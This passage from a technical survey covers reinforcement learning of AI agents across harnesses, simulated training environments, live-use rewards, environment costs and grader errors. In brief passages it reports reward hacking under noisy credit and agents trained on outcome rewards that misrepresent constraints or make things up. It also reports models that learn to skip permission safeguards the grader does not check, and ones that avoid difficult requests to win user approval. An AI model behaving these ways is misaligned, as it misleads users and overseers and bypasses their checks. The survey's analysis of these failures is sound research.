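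*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for agents that operate web browsers and desktop programs. It runs each attempt in its own container on a cloud service, because a full harness and its environment need more processing power and memory than the training machines have available.

Xu and colleagues used Polar to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 293 coding tasks in each of four harnesses. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

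| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 |

The gain in Codex is large because the model started with a low score, which Xu and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar tool formats. Even after training, the model scored lower in Codex than it had in Qwen Code before training. The model therefore probably gained much of the 22.6 points by learning to use Codex's interface rather than by getting better at programming. The gain in Qwen Code was three tasks out of 500.

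### Joining the calls

The simplest way to train on a run is to treat each model call as a separate example. This is correct but wasteful, because each call repeats most of the previous call's text. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, joining calls into longer examples reduced the number of examples over three training steps from 1,185 to 218, and the time from 190 minutes to 35.

Two calls can be joined exactly only if the later context begins with the earlier context and output, token for token. The tokens often fail to match even when the text is identical. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". The harness receives plain text and sends it back in the next request, where the tokeniser splits the word into "hav" and "ing", but the stored probabilities belong to the original tokens. Mismatches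 also arise when the program that formats messages for the model drops a marker from earlier reasoning, or when the server repairs a badly formed tool call before passing it on.

Agent Lightning v1.0 joins two calls only if all the tokens match, and otherwise starts a new training example. Polar requires only the earlier context to match, then inserts the model's original output tokens. Polar can therefore join more calls, but when the tokens differ, training evaluates the next output in a slightly different context from the one the model received. According to He and colleagues, substituting tokens this way makes the stored probabilities inaccurate.

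Compaction breaks the sequence more thoroughly, because the next context starts with a summary instead of the history. A subagent also starts with its own context. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) handles both by arranging the calls of a run in a tree. Calls with the same beginning share a trunk, and each different continuation becomes a branch. If the harness requested a turn again because the first answer was invalid, the system removes the abandoned branch.

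Breaks are common even in simple harnesses. In He and colleagues' coding experiment, only 36% of attempts had no breaks, and the average attempt produced 2.4 training examples. They used mini-SWE-agent, which normally has no compaction or subagents, so most of the breaks probably came from mismatched tokens.

### One reward for several pieces

The grader gives each attempt one reward, which every piece of the attempt receives. This complicates the group average in GRPO. Suppose two of eight attempts at the address task succeed, and each success breaks into three pieces while the failures stay whole. If GRPO averages over attempts, the advantages are still about +1.7 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. If it averages over pieces, there are six successes and six failures, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Training then encourages the same successful attempts less and discourages the failures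 more.

He et al. recommend counting by attempt, because the way a tokeniser splits a word shouldn't affect what the model learns. They report that Polar does this, while two other frameworks, slime and AReaL, count by piece.

The same choice arises when the algorithm averages over a batch. In He and colleagues' example, attempt A has two pieces of 50 and 100 tokens, attempt B has three pieces of 30 tokens each, and attempt C has one piece of 40 tokens. The table shows how much weight each attempt gets under three rules.

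| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Every piece counts equally | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Every attempt counts equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |

He and colleagues prefer the last rule. Counting every piece equally favours attempts that happen to break into more pieces, and counting every token equally made training unstable when a batch contained many long failures. They tested these choices by training Qwen3.5-9B on about 6,000 coding tasks. The best validation score was 35.0% with advantages counted by piece and tokens weighted equally, 33.1% when they corrected only the advantages, and 38.2% when they also gave every attempt equal weight. With about 400 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. The full training run is better evidence of whether the method works at all. It raised the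 model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

Even with correct averages, a reward shared by all calls in a run gives a subagent's mistake the same credit as the main agent's correction of it. Xu and colleagues trained on every call separately, gave each one the reward for the whole run, and saw significant reward hacking, which they attribute to the noisy credit.

### Slow and failed runs

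Some attempts finish in a minute and others take an hour. Expensive processors stand idle if the training program waits for the slowest attempt. Agent Lightning v1.0 starts an update as soon as it has enough finished attempts, and the proxy holds back new requests from unfinished attempts until the update is over, which the harness can't distinguish from a slow reply. He et al. report that training ran about twice as fast as when it waited for every attempt.

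Xiaomi trains on a much larger scale. Each training step of its MiMo-V2.6 models uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the system interrupts unfinished attempts and resumes them after the model is updated. A single trajectory can therefore contain outputs from several versions of the model.

A run may also never finish. Limiting the number of steps doesn't always work, because Codex has no such setting and harnesses count steps differently. Yu and colleagues therefore set a time limit and discard every run that ends in a timeout, a crash or a network fault. If they counted these runs as failures, training would discourage correct early steps because of a fault the model may not have caused. But discarding them also means the model isn't penalized for wasting time until the limit. Polar keeps the partial record of a run that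 timed out and labels it, so the person training the model can decide how to treat it.

### Whether the learning transfers

A model trained in only one harness may learn habits that suit only that harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a model that comes to depend on the order in which its harness arranges the history and does worse when that order changes.

Yu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training in one harness carries over to others. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on everyday office tasks, first by imitating a stronger model's successful runs and then by reinforcement learning. A version trained only in ZeroClaw, a light harness for personal assistants, gained 13.5 points there but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, about a quarter to a third as much. A version trained in all three gained 16.0 points in ZeroClaw, 9.5 in OpenClaw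 and 20.3 in Codex. The wider training didn't hurt performance in ZeroClaw, but the comparison didn't include a harness this version hadn't trained in.

Bai, Song and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment in October (*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They divided a harness into five components and had Claude Opus 4.7 write two variants of each.

| Component | Plain version | Variants |
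|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules within a product description, or within a story |
| Tools | Original names | Related names or meaningless names, both with decoy tools added |
| Observations | Raw output | Output with details of the servers, or of the tool's execution |
| Context | Full history | A summary and the last five turns, or the last three turns and a summary in a file |
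| Workflow | No fixed procedure | A plan first, or a plan and a progress check every three steps |

Bai and colleagues used 18 of the 243 (3⁵) harnesses that can be built from five components with three versions each. They wanted a small training set in which every version of one component appears equally often with every version of every other. Any two components have nine pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A theorem about such designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses. The smallest multiple of nine that meets this minimum is 18, which makes every pair appear exactly twice.

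For each task, the system picked one of the 18 harnesses at random and the one most similar to it, and used the two in successive training steps. The table compares Qwen3-30B-A3B trained this way with the same model trained for the same number of steps in only the plain harness. The scores are percentages on ClawGym-Bench, a test of general computer work. The unseen harnesses are 18 others from the 243.

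| Training | Plain harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 34.80 | 37.56 |
| Plain harness only | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

Training in 18 harnesses instead of one lowered the score in the plain harness by a negligible 0.19 points, but raised it by 10.48 points in the unseen harnesses and by 3.60 in Claude Code. The model trained in one harness scored almost 12 points lower in the unseen harnesses than in its own, while the model trained in 18 scored only 1 point lower.

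Claude Code is a harder test of transfer than the 18 unseen harnesses, which are new combinations of parts used in training. Some of them differ from a training harness in only one component. Training in the plain harness alone raised the model's score in Claude Code by 8.5 points, so most of the improvement there came from reinforcement learning in general, and varying the harness added less.

The advantage in Claude Code also depends on which single harness the researchers compare with. They tried four with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its average score in Claude Code over three benchmarks was 28.6 after training in the plain harness and 37.2 after training in all 18. Training in one harder harness, which had renamed tools, heavy compaction and regular progress checks, gave most of that gain, with a score of 36.1. But in the unseen harnesses, training in all 18 beat training in the harder one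 by 5 points.

Training the 4B model in all 243 harnesses gave lower scores than training it in the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the ones used for testing. The likely reason is the fixed budget of 300 steps with 16 tasks each, which allows about 270 groups of attempts per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243. Balance seems to matter too, since a model trained in a random set of 18 scored 4.9 points lower on ClawGym-Bench in unseen harnesses than one trained in the balanced set. Bai and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

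Training across harnesses also changed the agents' behavior. In sampled trajectories rated by GPT-5.4, the largest improvements were in tracking progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors. Yu and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning improved recovery from failed commands in Codex, although recovery remained the weakest ability they examined. Both results contradict the claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a better model doesn't improve an agent's response to a fault.

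### An experiment with almost no gain

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, got a much less encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four coding harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent). In those harnesses, success on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 0.5 to 0.8 points on average. In a minimal harness not used in training, the change was indistinguishable from zero (−0.03 to +0.13 points). The best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by 7.1 points.

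They also examined whether an algorithm that trains a model in several harnesses should compare attempts at a task only within each harness or pool them across harnesses. Suppose all attempts at a task in OpenHands succeed and all attempts in Aider fail. If the algorithm compares attempts only within each harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it pools them, the model learns from the successes, but what it learns may be specific to OpenHands. Pooling raised the share of trajectories with a usable advantage from 45% to 100%, but it did not clearly improve results in the unseen harness.

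This is weaker evidence against training across harnesses than it appears. Le and colleagues collected all the runs in advance, from only 183 tasks, so for most of the study the training data did not include new attempts by the updated model. Replacing the data once, halfway through, made no clear difference. The model was also weak, with success rates from 2% in Aider to 9% in OpenHands, and the study had no version trained in a single harness for comparison. Le and colleagues do show that a varied collection of old runs isn't enough to make a model work equally well in every harness.

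Song and colleagues had better results with live practice in complex harnesses. Training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on ClawGym-Bench by 10.0 points in OpenClaw and 14.8 in Claude Code. A model trained in both harnesses matched or beat the models trained in only one.

### Other harnesses as teachers

*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses other harnesses only for tasks on which every attempt fails, since those tasks give GRPO no training signal. A model writes variants of a base harness, each meant to fix a particular kind of failure. In training, the agent attempts each task eight times in the base harness. If all eight attempts fail, other language models choose eight promising variants, and the agent tries the task once in each. The new attempts replace the failed ones in the training update.

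The researchers tested the trained models in the base harness, without the variants. The table shows the average success rate of Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), coding tasks (SWE-Gym) and database tasks (DBBench).

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 17.5 | 56.9 |
| GRPO in the base harness | 49.0 | 22.5 | 64.0 |
| GRPO in the base harness and Claude Code | 46.7 | 23.3 | 62.8 |
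| GRPO with extra attempts in the base harness | 51.9 | 23.3 | 64.7 |
| Harness-S | 56.9 | 28.8 | 71.0 |

Mixing in Claude Code on every task lowered two of the three scores. This drop is larger than the one Bai and colleagues found in their plain harness, perhaps because Claude Code differs more from the base harness than their variants differed from each other. Harness-S did better than extra attempts in the base harness, so the gain didn't come just from trying again. The choice of variant also mattered, since picking variants at random gave an AppWorld score of 50.8, slightly below the result for extra attempts in the base harness.

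One example suggests how the model learned a skill from a harness variant. In the base harness, all eight attempts to recover a Venmo account failed. In a variant, the agent read the emailed code, reset the password and checked that the new one worked. After training, the model did the same for an Amazon account in the base harness. The model trained with ordinary GRPO requested a code and opened the inbox but didn't change the password.

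Using the harness variant ranked best for each AppWorld task raised the success rate over the base harness by 13.5 points before training, but by only 4.6 points after. As a share of the base harness's failures, the gain fell from 20% to 11%. This supports the environment view's prediction that training can teach a model to do some of what the harness does. But the variants targeted the untrained model's failures, and new variants designed for the trained model might help it more.

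The trained models also scored higher in Claude Code and OpenClaw than models trained with ordinary GRPO. They still did worse in those two harnesses than in the base harness, so some of their skill depended on the base harness.

### Simple harnesses or the deployed one

To train across harnesses, Xiaomi uses *mini-harnesses* instead of real products. They are built from a minimal loop with interchangeable prompts, tools and methods of managing context. *MiMo-V2.6* gives two reasons for avoiding products. First, products contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward doesn't measure, so the model can learn to ignore them. For example, a harness might tell the agent to ask for permission before changing Ana Ruiz's record. If the grader checks only the record, an agent that doesn't ask still gets the full reward. Second, the parts of a product depend on each other, so it is hard to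 change one without affecting the others.

Bai and colleagues' results allow a partial check of this choice, because they also trained models only in OpenClaw, a complex product, and tested them in Claude Code. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 30B model scored 36.3 after training in OpenClaw, 35.4 after training in the single plain harness, and 41.2 after training in the 18 simple ones. For the 4B model, the scores were 33.4, 28.6 and 37.2. Training in OpenClaw was no worse than training in one plain harness, and it was better for the small model. The advantage of the 18 simple harnesses came from their variety, which is easier to produce with simple parts. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a compromise that combines training in mini-SWE-agent, for a clean signal, with training in more complex harnesses.

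Other developers train in the harness they sell. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models trained with reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use, with the same tools, message format and orchestration. Cursor did the same with its Composer model. The argument is that customers will use the model in that harness, so training anywhere else is less relevant. A simplified harness may also lack the compaction, reminders and subagents that the model must handle in the product. Polar's results with Codex show how much a small model can gain from training in an unfamiliar product.

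The disadvantage affects people who use the model in another harness. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, it was almost 12 points in the unseen harnesses. Training in one harness can even make a model slightly worse in another. In 2 of 12 comparisons between an untrained model and one trained in the plain harness, the trained model scored about a point lower in Claude Code.

The Laguna developers tried to limit this problem. Before reinforcement learning, they trained their models on 1.3 billion tokens of runs from OpenHands, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and other harnesses. They kept each harness's own way of compacting context, planning and using subagents, and report that this variety improved generalisation in their internal tests.

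It is unclear how much performance the strongest models lose in a harness they weren't trained in. The controlled comparisons used models with at most 30 billion parameters, while Xiaomi's largest model has about a trillion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored relatively low on Harness-Bench in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which would be surprising if the model depended heavily on that harness. OpenAI may have trained it in many harnesses, or large models may adapt to new ones more easily.

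A company that sells only one harness also has a reason to train its model in several. Its harness will change, as Claude Code has, and a model that had learned habits suited to one version would soon be working in another.

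## How realistic a training environment must be

A model can lose some of its skill when it moves to a new harness, and it can lose more when it moves from a training environment to a company's real software. Developers can't avoid this by training on the real software, because reinforcement learning takes thousands of attempts, and the many that go wrong could damage real customer records. Developers therefore train agents on copies of the software. They have to decide how closely each copy should match the original and how many different copies to build, since on a fixed budget, making the copies more detailed means building fewer of them.

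### Building the copy

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi builds environments for office work. Each has a workspace of files and a set of programs that the agent can operate. Xiaomi collects real documents and either uses them directly or gives them to models as a pattern for new ones. When a program depends on an outside service, a group of agents writes a *mock*, a local program that imitates the service. The mock has to reproduce the operations it supports, their changes to stored data, the output format and the error messages.

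A good mock of the customer database would return both customers named Ana Ruiz. It would reject an update without a postcode, using the same error text as the real database. After a valid update, it would show the new address when the agent read the record again. A crude mock might answer every update with "success", even one without a postcode.

Xiaomi assembles an environment in four steps:

1. A planning agent chooses the files, tools and records that the scenario needs, and searches the web for realistic details.
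2. Other agents write the files and fill the databases in parallel, following the plan.
3. A review agent checks that names, dates, totals and references agree across the whole environment, and the system repairs whatever doesn't.
4. An agent explores the finished environment and writes tasks that suit it, along with criteria for grading them.

The third step matters because many office tasks involve comparing one source with another. If an invoice and a ledger disagree by accident, an agent that correctly reports the discrepancy could lose marks for it.

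Every attempt runs in its own sandbox with all its data stored locally. The system can reset the sandbox to a fixed starting state, so all the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same point.

Some services are too large or too varied to imitate in code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that coded environments behave predictably but exist only for domains that someone can specify as a program, which excludes search engines, for example. A language model can instead simulate the environment by reading the agent's tool call and writing a plausible result. Such a simulator can cover almost any domain, but it may contradict itself, for instance by showing an old address after reporting that the address was updated.

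### What a mock leaves out

Xiaomi counts it as an advantage that local mocks avoid network variability and service limits. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, list the same omission as a limitation of their generated environments, which don't simulate delays, network fluctuations or the error patterns of real systems. An agent that updated addresses for a real company could meet several problems that a typical mock lacks:

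- **Delays.** The update goes through but the reply never arrives, so the agent has to check the record before trying again.
- **Rate limits.** The service refuses further requests for a minute, and the agent has to wait.
- **Other users.** A colleague changes the phone number in record 4417 just after the agent has read it. If the agent then writes back the whole record, it undoes the colleague's change.
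- **Stale data.** The search page shows the old address for several minutes after a successful update.
- **Changing interfaces.** The company renames the postcode field, and a request that worked yesterday fails.

Adding such faults at random would make training noisier. If a mock dropped one connection in four, two attempts with identical actions could earn different rewards, and GRPO would attribute the difference to the actions. A designer can avoid most of this noise by making the fault part of the task's starting state, so that every attempt in the group loses the reply to its first update. The harness also has to show the model the fault instead of quietly retrying the request.

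*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Uber AI Solutions that deliberately includes failure states, missing data and ambiguous tool responses. The paper reports no measurements of whether training on the platform improves models.

### One detailed environment

In *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) argue for detailed training environments. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells such environments. Corecraft simulates customer support at an online shop for PC parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. Some records are incomplete and some timestamps conflict.

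Corecraft's search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. This realistic detail caused several leading models to make mistakes. When Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for all of November's orders for a product, it received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A mock tool that returned every match at once would not have exposed this mistake.

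Experts wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. Mehta and colleagues then trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with 16 attempts per task and one pass through the tasks. The reward was the share of criteria that a judging model marked as satisfied. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
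| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| Tau2-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

Tau2-bench's retail tasks resemble Corecraft's, so some transfer to them is unsurprising. Toolathlon is a more demanding test of transfer because its 108 long tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. After training, the model solved 19 of them in all three runs, up from 10. It also took 33 turns per task instead of 28, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploration.

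These results show that training in Corecraft helped, but not that its realism was the reason. Testing the effect of realism would require training the same model in a simplified Corecraft, with synthetic tasks or fewer kinds of record, which Mehta and colleagues leave to future work. The missing comparison matters more than usual because Surge's business depends on customers paying for quality.

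Skills learned in environments made largely by models can also transfer to other tests. Xiaomi released about 1,000 office-work training tasks and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on MiMo's trajectories. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 62.2 to 70.6 on Xiaomi's test of similar tasks. The model also gained 2.8 points on a corrected version of Toolathlon and 5.3 on OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about documents. The Toolathlon gain is smaller than Corecraft's, but the two models differ about fortyfold in size, so the difference can't be attributed to the environments.

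### Hundreds or thousands of generated environments

Three groups have tested the opposite strategy of having language models write many environments cheaply. Song and colleagues generated 191 environments from the situations implied by existing collections of tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 in *Agent World Model* (2026), starting from little more than 100 popular website names. Dong, Lu and colleagues generated 1,978 in *Agent-World* (2026) and had agents collect real data from the web to fill the databases.

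In Agent World Model, GPT-5 invents a scenario, such as a shop or a travel site, and writes ten tasks that users might want done. It then designs a database in which those tasks are possible, fills it with sample data and writes the tools. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an agent's attempt. Starting with the tasks helps ensure that the environment contains what the tasks need, but it also means the environment contains little else. An agent in a real company has to find the right record among many irrelevant tables and tools.

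The whole process costs about $0.57 per environment, but bugs are common. Two judging models checked 100 environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. By their estimates, the bugs made 14% and 12% of the tasks impossible. The same models rated about half of EnvScaler's tasks impossible. Dong and colleagues test each generated tool but keep it if it passes more than half of its tests, so some unreliable tools remain.

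Models still improved in these environments. EnvScaler raised Qwen3-8B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 28.9 to 41.9. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 37.6, and the full gain required first training the model to imitate a larger model's trajectories. Agent-World raised the same model's score from 40.4 to 51.4 on a newer version of BFCL and from 2.4 to 8.9 on MCP-Mark, a hard test with real applications. Its training began with 40,000 trajectories from a ByteDance model, so an unknown part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

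A training environment's topic seems to matter little. Song and colleagues ranked their environments by similarity to those in BFCL and trained one model by imitation on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. The two scored almost the same, and both beat the untrained model. Like Corecraft's gains on Toolathlon, this suggests that models learn general habits of tool use.

All three groups found that more environments helped:

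- With Agent World Model, training a 4-billion-parameter model in only 10 environments severely damaged its performance, probably through overfitting. Training in 100 produced substantial gains, and 526 produced more.
- With Agent-World, the average score in four test areas rose from 18.4 with no environments to 38.5 with all 1,978. Progress slowed after 500.
- With EnvScaler, the steepest rise came from the first 20 environments.

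Some of this benefit may come from more data. Song and colleagues drew the smaller sets of environments from one fixed collection of trajectories, so a model trained in fewer environments also saw fewer examples. The comparison of 18 harnesses with one avoided this problem by keeping the number of training steps the same.

### An interface that looks like a skill

The best-looking result for Agent World Model depends on the interface used in the test. Training raised Qwen3-8B's overall BFCL score from 53.8 to 65.9. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark through an interface with only two tools, one that lists the available functions and one that calls them. On single calls to synthetic functions, training raised the score from 59.6 to 80.4.

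Dong and colleagues later tested both models on the next version of BFCL, and each scored 90.2 in that category. The untrained model could evidently already make these calls with a suitable interface. EnvScaler's model scored 33.7 in the first test and 88.5 in the second, an even larger difference. Much of Agent World Model's gain on BFCL therefore probably comes from skill with the two-tool interface.

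The improvement on Tau2-bench is more robust. In Dong and colleagues' tests, training with Agent World Model raised the 8B model's score from 26.2 to 34.4 and the 14B model's from 32.4 to 39.0. These gains of 7 to 8 points are similar to Corecraft's gain on the retail part of the benchmark, and Agent World Model's environments cost less than a dollar each. A fair comparison would need the same model, though, because GLM 4.6 started from a much higher score and had less room to improve.

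### Reshaping environments around a weakness

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, take existing environments and change them to suit the agent that is learning. Despite its name, EnvHarness wraps the environment rather than the model. It leaves the original program alone and changes only what passes between it and the agent. There are three kinds of change:

- A *Stage* changes the starting state. In the address task, it might add a third Ana Ruiz with a similar email.
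- A *Contract* changes the rules or the observations. It might refuse to send the confirmation message until the agent has read the updated record.
- A *Chain* joins two tasks, so that the agent has to change the address and then process a refund.

A program called EnvRigger chooses the changes automatically, except for Chains. It runs the agent on a task, looks for a weakness in the trajectories, writes a Stage or Contract that targets that weakness, and runs the agent again. If the altered task is impossible or too easy, EnvRigger revises or rejects the change. The original grader still scores the result, which avoids the risk of writing a faulty new one.

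Huang and colleagues achieved the 9.0-point gain on held-out tasks without training the model's weights. They extracted written advice, or *skills*, from the agent's trajectories and added it to the context of later runs. On unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 61.4% with skills from the original environments and 70.4% with skills from the reshaped ones. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller; on SWE-bench Verified, Gemini-3.5-Flash gained 2.7 points, about the standard deviation between runs.

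A separate experiment used reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model, with mixed results. Training in the reshaped environments instead of the original ones raised the success rate on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task from 81.4% to 87.9%, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, from 66.0% to 67.4%. On unfamiliar kinds of ALFWorld task, it lowered the rate from 89.6% to 88.8%.

Huang and colleagues also compared reshaping environments with adding more of them, again using written skills. The agent solved 47.7% of the held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks without any skills. With skills from 300 environments, it solved 54.8% if the environments were reshaped, 52.1% if they were original and 50.4% if a program had generated them. The comparison used the same number of environments in each case but not the same amount of computing, because reshaping required extra runs to diagnose weaknesses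 and check each change.

Many useful changes to a training environment make it less realistic. For example, One Contract rejects any code that the agent submits without running the tests, although a real repository would accept it. This forces the agent to practise running the tests, which it would otherwise skip. The restriction can improve training as long as the agent keeps the habit once it is removed.

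### Learning from live use

A company with a popular product can also use its users' real requests and data for training. Barber and Denain mention Cursor as a developer that can turn user data into training tasks. On a smaller scale, *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi collects real programming requests from its employees and has agents write tests for them. Each request then becomes a task in a sandbox, which the model can attempt many times without affecting anyone.

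A more direct method does without the sandbox and uses people's reactions as the reward. A coding product could record whether a user accepts an edit, keeps the code or complains in the next message. At regular intervals, the developer would update the model from these reactions, check the new version and release it to collect the next batch. Short intervals keep the data close to the current model's behaviour, but give the developer less time to notice that an update has made the model worse.

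GRPO does not suit live use because a user normally asks for something once and gets one answer, so there is no group of attempts to compare. The training program needs another estimate of the expected reward, such as an average over all requests. If users accept 80% of edits, every accepted edit has an advantage of +0.2 and every rejected one −0.8, whether the request was to correct a typo or redesign a database. A good answer to a very hard request will often count as a failure. Such errors average out over enough requests, but they slow learning, which favors products with millions of users. A learned estimate of each request's difficulty, as in PPO, would reduce these errors.

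Rewards based on user reactions also reflect only what users notice. A customer who receives a refund may be satisfied even if the agent has misdescribed the refund policy. Arora and colleagues report that, when rewards depended only on the outcome, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward and made something up in about 4%. They give no details of how they counted these cases. A model trained on user approval could also learn to avoid risky requests, for example by asking another question instead of attempting a difficult edit.

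Developers can limit these problems by combining user reactions with checks of the code or database. They can also test each update on a fixed set of sandboxed tasks before release. Live use therefore reduces the need for realistic mocks in training, but developers still need them for testing.

### What environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviews give prices from around the beginning of 2026. A replica of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, though rare software engineering tasks cost $20,000. Customers paid four to five times as much for exclusive use. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures per quarter.

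Sellers of environments include specialised startups and older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, whose main advantage is finding people quickly to write tasks. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies such as Salesforce are natural partners because they know their own products' edge cases best.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

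Replicas are harder for a smaller developer to afford. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on computing for the reinforcement learning of its largest model, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. Nine replicas at $300,000 each would have cost more, which helps to explain why Xiaomi has agents write its mocks.

Generated environments cost very little by comparison. Agent World Model's cost $0.57 for an environment with ten tasks, or about 6 cents per task. The computing to train on each task costs far more, about $2,400 by the environment company Mechanize's estimate. If 14% of the tasks are impossible and a laboratory trains on them anyway, it wastes an average of $336 for every task in the set, so spending even $50 per task on finding the impossible ones could save money. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people keep using AI to write buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

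### Whether fidelity itself helps

Corecraft and Agent World Model differ in their tasks, graders, models and amount of training, so comparing them can't show how much fidelity matters. Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison by training models on the same tasks with the same tools, either in the coded environments or with GPT-5 simulating the environment. In a separate experiment, they varied the grader in the coded environments. The table averages the results for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

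| Training environment | BFCL | Tau2-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| Simulated by GPT-5 | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Coded; judge sees only the trajectory | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Coded; judge also sees changes in the database | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

Models trained in the coded environments with the better judge outperformed those trained in the simulated ones at every model size and on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the consistency of a real database, which provides a more stable learning signal. But a simulated environment has no database to inspect, so its judge probably saw only the trajectory. When the judge in the coded environments saw only the trajectory, their advantage disappeared on two of the three benchmarks. The improvement may therefore come mostly from better grading. Better grading is still a good reason to use a real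 database, but it isn't evidence that models learn more from realistic responses.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also casts doubt on the value of realism. It ranks environments by how well a model trained in each performs in other domains. ALFWorld, which simulates realistic household tasks, ranked lowest, while Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, did much better. The ranking was related less to realism than to how much text the agent had to read at each step and how many steps the tasks took. However, the environments differ in many ways at once, which makes the effect of realism hard to isolate. ALFWorld also lacks the kind of realism that matters to a company, since it has no rate limits or colleagues who edit the same record.

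An experiment to separate fidelity from breadth could start with 100 detailed business applications that include delays, rate limits, other users and stale data. The researchers would then make a plain copy of each by switching those features off. Starting from the detailed version means that both copies can have the same tasks and a grader that checks the same database fields. They would train the same model in the same harness under four conditions, each with 2,000 tasks:

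| | 10 applications | 100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 tasks in each | 20 tasks in each |
| Detailed | The same 200 tasks in each | The same 20 tasks in each |

Every condition would get the same number of attempts per task and the same token budget. The budget has to be generous, because agents in the detailed versions will use extra steps to wait and check. Each condition also needs several separate training runs, since one lucky run could easily outweigh the effect of a few rate limits. The final test would use plain and detailed versions of applications that no model had trained on.

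If detailed training helped only in the detailed tests, the models would have learned to handle particular faults, and developers could add those faults to cheap environments. If it also helped in the plain tests, the detail would be teaching more general skills, as Surge believes. Switching the features off one at a time would then show which are worth imitating.

A buyer would also need a comparison at equal spending, rather than with equal numbers of replicas. At the prices Barber and Denain report, $3 million buys either 10 replicas of the quality quoted for Slack or 150 ordinary website replicas, before the cost of tasks.

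## Errors in graders and test infrastructure

Wang and colleagues got better training results when the judge could see the database, which suggests that grading matters at least as much as realism. A grader can reject a success or accept a failure. Either mistake distorts evaluation scores and training rewards.

### One faulty grader, used twice

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts at the address task, and the grader rejects 5% of successes and accepts 10% of failures. The grader passes 57 of the 60 successes and 4 of the 40 failures, so the measured success rate is 61%. That is close to the true rate of 60%, but 4 of the 61 rewards go to failures.

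The errors nearly cancel only because the agent succeeds about two thirds of the time. If the true success rate is p, this grader reports 0.10 + 0.85p. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would score 35.5%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 86.5%, so a real gap of 60 points shrinks to 51. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by calculating (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.60. But the error rates may differ between agents. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a grader that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

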